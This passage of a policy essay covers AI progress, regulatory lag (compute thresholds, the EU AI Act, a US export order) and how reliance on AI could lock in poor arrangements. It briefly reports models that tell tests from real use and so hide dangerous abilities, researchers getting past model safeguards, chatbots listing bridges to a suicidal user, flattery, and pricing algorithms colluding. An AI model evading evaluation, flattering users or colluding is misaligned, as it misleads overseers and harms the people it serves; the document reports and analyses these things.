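Evidence from 2026 supports this for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, far less than a century of progress in a decade would imply.

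By contrast, diffusion hardly slows AI companies down, because the people who invent a new model there can start using it the same week. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on AI coding also grew a hundredfold in six months.

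Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against harms that need only a few users. The atomic bomb transformed international politics when only one country had it, and that country had fewer than 20. And slow diffusion helps only if institutions use the time, which Parliament largely failed to do with the cotton mills. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a new technology needs permission. Driverless taxis can't operate until a city changes its rules, so they can't get far ahead of them. The argument is weaker for chatbots, which an office can start using the same day.

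### The slowest task

Some economists doubt that even research would speed up so much, because the slowest necessary step limits how fast a job can be done. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI designed it instantly, patients would still wait eight years.

Cunningham and colleagues work out a version for AI itself. Suppose a system depends on two processes whose computing requirements add together. If their efficiencies are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the system's efficiency *A* satisfies 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. When both are 1, *A* is 0.5. If AI raises *A*₂ to 9, *A* rises to 0.9, but no further improvement in *A*₂ can bring it above 1. Progress speeds up and then stalls until somebody improves the other process. They cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who makes a similar point about researchers. If AI can do only some of the tasks in a research project, giving it more computing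 power helps less and less unless the number of people grows too.

Cunningham and colleagues also examine whether AI progress can already keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They roughly estimate that it could if each extra point on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The best Claude model's score rose 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, but that the gain per point has been rising. They therefore conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration but might soon.

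Politics can also slow technology down. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speed-up would be uneven. They expect it to be fastest in mathematics and computer science, and slower in fields that need long experiments, such as drug development. The dispute is mostly about how much of the economy resembles drug development. Even if most of it does, institutions could still fall far behind in the rest. For example, a government that keeps up with new medicines may have no rules for a new kind of software weapon.

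### A way out of old lock-ins

Rapid change can also free people from an arrangement they were stuck in. In the second of Arthur's examples, technique A gave each newcomer a return of 20 once a hundred people had adopted it, while B gave only 4. If a third technique gave its first user 21, newcomers would immediately choose it over A, because they would not need to wait for others to adopt it first. The faster technology improves, the sooner such a technique is likely to appear.

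Something similar can happen in the switching game, where a firm that switched alone got 0. Suppose new software can read both the old and new forms, so a firm that switches alone now gets 4. A firm that keeps the old rule gets 3, so each firm does better by switching, whatever the other does.

A large enough improvement is also hard for incumbents to block, as the telegraph was for the couriers.

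But a rule can survive the technique it was written for, as the rules on coal wagons did. The new technique may also become locked in, and sooner than the old one. In Puffert's version of Arthur's first model, it takes roughly 400 purchases on average before one technique is certain to take the whole market. A government that wants to help the other technique therefore has about ten years to act if people make 40 purchases a year, but about one year if they make 400.

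## Where institutions lag behind AI, and who resists change

At the start of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person up to about ten minutes. A year later, they could complete some that would take half an hour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give these figures in the second International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on. They write that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If the length of these tasks tripled every year, a law that took four years would apply to systems that could do tasks 81 times as long as those possible when drafting began.

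Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and warn that governments acting too early may entrench rules that don't work.

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models. They have internal models more capable than those they sell, and they disclose little about their training data. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR based this on internal data that Anthropic had shared with it over about 11 weeks. It also concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown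 calls*. An official who relied on the August report would have overestimated the time available.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them. Several have chosen the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a small firm can be confident that the law doesn't apply to it.

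| Rule | Takes effect | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | October 2023, rescinded January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | January 2025 | 10²⁵ | A ban on certain investments |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures and incident reports |
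| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with outside audits from 2028 |

In California and New York, AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains.

The amount of training was a reasonable guide to a model's ability when companies improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. They have since found that a model also does better if it uses more computing power when it answers, by working through intermediate steps first. If a model needs 10¹⁵ operations for a quick answer and 100 times as many to reason about a hard problem, a billion of the longer answers would take 10²⁶ operations. That equals the American threshold, but none of those operations would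 count as training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025, eight months before California adopted its threshold, that governments were basing laws on the older method just as companies were turning to the newer one.

Training has also become more efficient. For example, a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computing. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, accept that developers need a clear line but argue that one based on computing will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

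The gap between California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and what AI models can do was wider than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. California's law may therefore still cover the models that matter most, but a developer doesn't have to publish a safety report for a capable model that falls below the threshold.

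When Anthropic endorsed the California bill in 2025, it called 10²⁶ FLOPs "an acceptable starting point", but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Outsiders can't check this because the other companies keep their training compute totals secret.

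Choosing a different single number may not help much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results of Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on an index of ability.

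| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped companies at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. This combination would probably describe the danger better but lose the simplicity that made lawmakers choose a threshold.

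How long a bad threshold lasts depends on who can change it. The EU can apply its strictest duties to a model below 10²⁵ if it judges the model risky enough, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. A federal executive order of June 2026 left the threshold for its voluntary scheme to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An official can revise a threshold in weeks, though with less public debate than a legislature would have.

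### Europe's moving deadline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first draft sorted AI systems mainly by their use and set the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and policing. It had no threshold for general-purpose models, so legislators added one during the negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
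| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on the worst uses apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The delay becomes law, six days before the duties were due |
| December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
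| August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products such as toys and medical devices |

The wait from proposal to working rules for a hiring system has therefore grown from just over five years to more than six and a half. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules were postponed mainly because the Act relies on technical standards that were not ready. These standards describe how a company can show it has complied. Companies and member states complained that nobody could be sure what compliance meant.

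This complaint was fair. As with the Factory Act of 1833, the delay came between passing the law and being able to enforce it. But the companies that asked for more time also saved money by getting it, and a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the AI Act originally provided.

The EU postponed only some of its AI rules. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot began the same day for new systems. The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban applied from 2 December 2026, five months after the law was adopted. The EU probably moved quickly on this because the harm was easy to recognise and few companies wanted to defend it.

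EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's member governments, stresses that the new dates are fixed, which now leaves little room for argument about whether the EU is late. If the standards are finished and the duties begin in December 2027, the EU will have been slow. A second postponement for the same reason would suggest that the companies and governments involved gain more from unfinished standards than from finished ones.

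### Export law for a chatbot

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, but it had no law that fitted the problem. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to cooperate with the government before releasing advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees, could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

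According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the order to another American company. That company had told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. In a statement quoted by LBC, it said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

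Congress wrote export law to keep goods and technical knowledge from leaving the country, and using a model over the internet is not clearly an export of either. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. Within two weeks, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued.

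The order was also a poor match for the danger. An attack on a hospital's computers is just as harmful when an American tricks a model into writing it as when a foreigner does. The department restricted foreigners because the law it was using concerned them.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI reportedly came under similar pressure, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions within weeks. The government never published its letter of 12 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that this secrecy led some people to suspect that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.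 With a statutory test for dangerous models, Anthropic could have contested the finding and its rivals would have known what to fix.

Still, the episode shows that institutions can lag even when a government acts quickly. The government took only days to restrict a model it thought dangerous, but it had no public standard, no body competent to apply one and no way to appeal. Creating these would have taken years.

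### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart call this kind of improvisation *regulatory debt*, which builds up when a government handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes and other industries. They take the idea from programming, where Ward Cunningham described hasty code as a debt in 1992. A team that ships hasty code gets a working product sooner but spends extra time on every later change. If the team never rewrites the code, it eventually spends all its time on repairs.

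Their main example is privacy. In 1973 an American government committee proposed that people should have the right to see and correct any records kept about them. Congress applied these rights to federal agencies' records in 1974 but left out private companies. It then passed narrow laws in response to scandals. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When internet companies began collecting far more revealing data, no general law covered them. AI developers now train their models on such data, so a law about AI has to deal with this gap in privacy law as well as the new technology.

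Ramzanali and Lenhart make the same point about a proposal by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, for an industry body to oversee AI. He modelled it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces nearly a century of securities law, under a government agency that can overrule it. An AI version would have no law to enforce and no agency above it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with power over safety tests, data and competition. This is harder than rewriting old code, because Congress has to get the agency past companies that have built their businesses on gaps in the law. A bill that tries to settle privacy, competition and AI together also draws opposition from every firm with a stake in any of them. Ramzanali and Lenhart grant that a patch to existing law may be better than nothing, but their more useful point is that a patch has drawbacks,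 which are easy to forget when it is passed.

### Companies for and against rules

Some AI companies and investors have spent heavily to prevent state regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

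Leading the Future's backers want a single federal law because they say a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. Their worry about a patchwork has some basis, since the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed a good deal from California's bill. New York's version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and made the law much more like California's.

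Those amendments weaken both the law and the argument for override. The three states' laws are now "substantially harmonized" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In practice they set a national standard, because no large developer will make a separate model for Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

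Opponents of state laws have had less success in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. Illinois still passed its law the following summer and went further than the other two states by requiring yearly independent audits.

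Other companies ask for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic first supported only transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for regulation similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's control of aircraft. Outside testers would check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

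A company could want such a law for both sincere and selfish reasons. Suppose two AI companies would each lose 5 in sales if both waited for safety tests, but a company that waited alone would lose 30 to its rival. If each values the safety gained by joint testing at 10, both will support a law that makes everyone wait, but neither will wait without one. Bengio and colleagues also describe this pressure. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, while many of the people harmed by a bad release are not customers of either.

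On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and called on Congress to impose waiting periods on everybody. Critics see mostly self-interest in the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It also notes that the shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, although index funds had to buy them that day.

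More serious evidence comes from a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers and that later leaked. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports, and let companies pay the people who test their models. They say it would also have made blocking a dangerous model so hard that critics doubted anyone would use the power. The bill went beyond what Anthropic had asked for in public. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the company has promised to rewrite parts of it, and Amodei says he opposes broadly overriding state laws.

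The lower training threshold suggests the opposite motive, since it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law. The evidence on motive is therefore mixed, but lawmakers don't need to settle that question. They can read a bill and see who chooses the testers, who pays them and how strong the proof must be before the government can stop a release.

Companies that oppose rules also have an argument that doesn't depend on their motives. Amodei accepts that regulators often know too little to regulate complicated products well, and the training threshold shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. But this is a better argument for rules that officials can revise than for having no rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that even a national AI regulator was a bad idea.

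### Docks, taxis and therapists

Workers and professions resist the use of AI and other automation in their own jobs, and some have much stronger arguments than others.

About 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract they won in early 2025 runs until 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and ties some partly automated machinery to new jobs. The union said it wanted to protect its members' work. Employers said ports need modern machines to handle more cargo on the same land.

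The evidence for the employers' case is mixed. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, automated ports had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent, but productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 per cent. A ban may therefore cost shippers less than the employers claim, though it prevents ports from finding out whether newer machines do better. There are also other ways to protect dockworkers. In 1960, those on the West Coast accepted machines in return for guarantees.

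Drivers' unions have asked for laws that require a person on board driverless vehicles. California's legislature passed such a rule for heavy lorries in 2023 and again in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it each time. Boston city councillors proposed a similar rule for robotaxis in 2025, with support from the Teamsters, the main drivers' union. Supporters cited jobs and safety.

The best evidence on safety is against the opponents of driverless cars. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips with human driving on similar roads and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The study was not independent, and the cars had driven mostly in warm cities, so Boston had good reason to ask how they would cope with snow. A winter trial could answer this. A permanent rule that a driver must sit in the car would apply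 whatever the trial showed and remove most of the savings, so it looks more like protection for drivers than for passengers.

The case for limits on AI therapy is stronger. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. The state's social workers supported the law and said untrained software could hurt vulnerable people. Researchers at Stanford had found that several chatbots responded dangerously to signs of suicidal thinking. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots listed the bridges.

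Software built for therapy may do better. In a trial at Dartmouth College with 210 adults, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among patients who used a therapy chatbot for four weeks, and by much less among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist. These results don't justify allowing just any chatbot to be marketed as a therapist, but the Illinois law requires a human licence to offer therapy, so a company can't qualify by showing that its software works. The requirement also protects therapists' incomes while many patients can't find a therapist.

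An agency may hold AI back even when it has no income to protect. Amodei estimates that a new drug usually takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. If AI produces many more good candidates, they will have to wait in a process designed for fewer and worse ones. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a computer simulation in place of, say, an animal test. This is sensible advice, and regulators could still reject a simulation that turned out to be unreliable.

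### A closing delay or a stuck state

AI safety laws in the American states look slow but not stuck. California's Governor Newsom vetoed a broad bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. New York and then Illinois built on it within ten months. Each new law had a sponsor who gained from passing it, and each could copy from the one before, much as Parliament's factory Acts did. The EU is also working through its ordinary procedures, though the people writing its standards have so far missed their deadline.

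The federal government is closer to being stuck. Many people in Washington are working on AI bills, but legislators who value state AI laws won't support a bill that overrides them, and companies have little reason to support one that doesn't. Companies that want no regulator gain from every year without an agreement. Unlike the rulers in the political replacement effect, they are mostly protecting income, so some of them might accept real testing in return for a single set of federal rules.

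Several dates will help show whether institutions are only slow or are stuck. California's review of its threshold is due in January 2027. If the legislature knew that most of a leading company's models fell below the threshold and still left it unchanged, it could no longer plead ignorance. The EU's postponed duties are due in December 2027, and Illinois's audits in January 2028. A federal law that cancelled the state laws without replacing them with working tests would be a worse sign than no federal law, because it would stop the states from continuing to learn.

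## How reliance on AI could entrench a poor arrangement

Reliance on AI could also leave people stuck in an arrangement that nobody set out to defend, because each person's sensible use of AI makes the alternatives a little worse. This differs from companies opposing rules or unions opposing machines, since those groups usually know what they are protecting. The evidence ranges from experiments on language models to untested arguments.

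### Checking less

Suppose a worker asks an AI system to draft a report. She can check the draft against its sources or send it off as it is. Checking takes longer, and if most drafts are sound it seldom finds anything. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models what happens when many people face this choice. The model adapts Arthur's equation for techniques that become more valuable as more people use them. A person's benefit from a way of working is

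*U* = *P*/*C* + *rn*

where *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, *n* is the number of people working the same way, and *r* is the gain from each of them. In Arthur's version more users always help. In Hila's, *P* also depends on *n*. It may rise at first, but once enough people delegate, it falls, because unchecked errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them.

Hila gives no numbers, but a simple example shows the trap. Suppose a report takes 2 hours with checking and 1 hour if the worker delegates, meaning she accepts the draft unchecked. Working the same way as everyone else adds 2 to her benefit. While the others check, a checked report has a quality of 9 and an unchecked one 8. Once the others delegate, the quality of an unchecked report falls to 3, and that of a checked one falls to 7 because the worker is out of practice and her sources contain other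 people's errors.

| | Others check | Others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 9/2 + 2 = 6.5 | 7/2 + 0 = 3.5 |
| She delegates | 8/1 + 0 = 8 | 3/1 + 2 = 5 |

Each person gets more by delegating, whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 5, although each would get 6.5 if they all checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to check everything would not last by itself. Audits could solve the problem by penalizing people who send unchecked reports. If the penalties averaged 2 per unchecked report, checking would give the higher payoff in both columns.

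Skills lost through reliance on AI are hard to restore. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a hospital where junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while senior ones fall out of practice. The AI then trains on diagnoses that the doctors have merely confirmed, so a mistake they both make looks like a confirmed diagnosis. The hospital could still switch the system off in principle, but legal authority over a system is of little use to an organisation with no workable alternative, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. It suggests keeping human expertise and independent fallback systems, and testing the procedure for switching to them. For example, a hospital could have its doctors read one scan in twenty without AI.

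Hila's model is purely theoretical. It assumes that quality falls once adoption passes some level, but does not estimate that level. AI systems are also becoming more accurate, so people get stuck only if errors spread and skills decay faster than the systems improve. Hila also describes two better outcomes, one in which a minority keeps checking and another in which organisations demand sources and audits. The model therefore shows how people could get stuck, but not that this is the most likely result.

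### Hearing one's own opinion back

People learn from chatbots, and companies train chatbots partly on what people write to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could make a whole population confident in a false belief. The researchers studied the loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Every round, each person takes a new, imprecise measurement and consults the same AI, which combines everyone's current beliefs. Each person mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on her own earlier opinion.

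Suppose the AI gives each of 100 people's beliefs a tenth of its full weight. Together, they supply as much evidence as ten people would at full weight. If each person also gives the AI's answer a tenth of its full weight, she receives as much evidence as one person supplied (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), so the feedback returns at its original strength. If both weights are 0.2, the feedback returns four times as strong (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4) and grows on every pass, so early errors soon outweigh the new measurements. In general, the group settles on the truth if the number of people multiplied by the two weights is 1 or less, and on a wrong value if it is more.

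With 100 people, weights just above a tenth are enough. But the theorem doesn't determine how wrong the group will be. If the average of the early measurements happens to be almost correct, the group may lock in only a trivial error. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a chatbot with a million users does not automatically pass the threshold.

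In the simulation, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. Opinions on this were split at first, with an average near the middle, but after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9. However, the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, and they never saw new evidence. The result shows what a language model does in this role, and real people might be more stubborn.

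The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster once a new version trained on more recent human data replaces the old one.

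| Test, using the main measure of variety | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Change in trend at three version switches | Downward each time |
| Effect of switches on the most active 1 per cent of users | Downward, but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07) |

Other measures of variety gave mostly the same results for two of the switches but mixed results for the third. Among the most active users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

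Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety dropped when versions changed. A new version may be better at certain tasks and draw more people to them. The variety of concepts is also a poor guide to belief, because two people can both write about abortion and hold opposite views. This is early evidence that something about new versions narrows what people write, but it doesn't show that any false belief has become locked in.

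### Assistants that remember old values

An assistant could hold people back even if it served them faithfully, because it would rely on a record of what they used to value. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind tested this idea by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. They represented each person's values as a list of 60 numbers, and the values that best suited current conditions as another list that drifted over time. At each step, people learned from experience and moved towards their neighbours' values, while each assistant pulled its user towards its record of that user's past values. The assistant updated this record with a delay.

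For one person with one assistant, under steady drift, the person's values lag behind conditions by

(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) steps

where *w* is how fast she learns from experience, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its record, and *α* is how strongly it pulls her. With the researchers' usual learning speed of 0.05, the formula gives these lags:

| Pull (*α*) | Updating speed (*λ*) | Lag in steps |
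|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |

The second row uses the standard settings, under which the assistant doubles the lag. An assistant that updates its record faster does much less harm.

People in the simulation stop using an assistant when its record no longer matches their values. But if an assistant holds its user back, its record still matches her values, so she keeps trusting it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch that does appear.

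In another version, conditions depend partly on institutions, which follow the average of people's values. If institutions respond to public opinion as fast as people learn from experience, conditions change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, even if assistants have no influence. Under the standard settings that fraction falls to a third, and with the stronger pull of 0.5 it falls to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because slow-changing people hold back institutions too.

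The model's equations describe slow adaptation better than permanent entrapment. In one run, people whose assistants exerted a strong pull were still badly adapted long after a sudden change in conditions. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped, but the run lasted only 150 steps. In the basic equations for one person and one assistant, the record catches up with the person once conditions stop changing. The pull then disappears, and she eventually adapts. Under constant drift, she stays behind by a fixed amount.

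The researchers chose the strength of the pull rather than measuring it in real users. They also assumed that society is moving in a good direction. They acknowledge that if it were moving towards abolishing basic rights, an assistant that tied people to their old values might protect them. As a remedy, they propose an assistant that loosens its pull when its user falls behind. That sounds reasonable, but the assistant would need some way to tell which values suit the times, and people disagree about that.

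There is better evidence for the more basic claim that AI can change people's minds. In an experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. This suggests that AI's influence can also weaken entrenched beliefs.

### Habits that AI agents form together

AI agents increasingly deal with one another, and a group of them can settle on a convention that no developer chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this in experiments with groups of 24 copies of one language model. They repeatedly picked two copies at random to play a game in which each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both copies gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's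 prompt listed its last five games but did not mention the group.

With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. A copy nearly always kept its letter after matching its partner and switched after failing to match, so any letter that got ahead spread fast.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single copies had no preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups tended to settle on M. The copies reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After one pair of failed games, a copy chose M 85 per cent of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped,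 it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A developer who tested one copy with no history would have missed this bias.

Once a group had settled on a letter, it kept using that letter indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to see how many it took to convert the rest. An experiment with human groups had put the share needed at about 25 per cent. For the language models, it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group was leaving. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

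Critics argued that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the group biases and the tipping points, which the critics had overlooked. The biases are the better answer, since the standard theory of these games predicts that each letter is equally likely to win. Even if a group had learned its convention from training data, the convention would be just as hard to change.

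These are the most direct observations of AI systems in this area, but the letters were all equally good, so a group lost nothing by being stuck with one. Conventions can be harmful in other settings. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating, which benefits sellers at buyers' expense. The models in the letter game are also old, and every group consisted of copies of a single model. The tipping point varied so much among just four models that assuming any particular figure for the agents companies use today would be unwise.

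### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People influence institutions openly by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers might refuse an order. The paper makes this argument about whole societies and does not test it with a simulation or an experiment.

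Suppose a government collects 100 in revenue, 80 of it from workers. Its leaders are considering a measure worth 5 to them that would cut workers' earnings, and the tax they pay, by a quarter. The measure would cost the government 20, so the leaders drop it. If AI companies supplied 90 of the revenue and workers only 10, the same measure would cost 2.5, and the leaders would have reason to go ahead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

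Reliance starts when AI can do much of people's work better or more cheaply. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human analysts may fear falling behind its neighbours. Employers and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes them need AI more. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result, unlike a deliberate attempt by rulers to entrench themselves.

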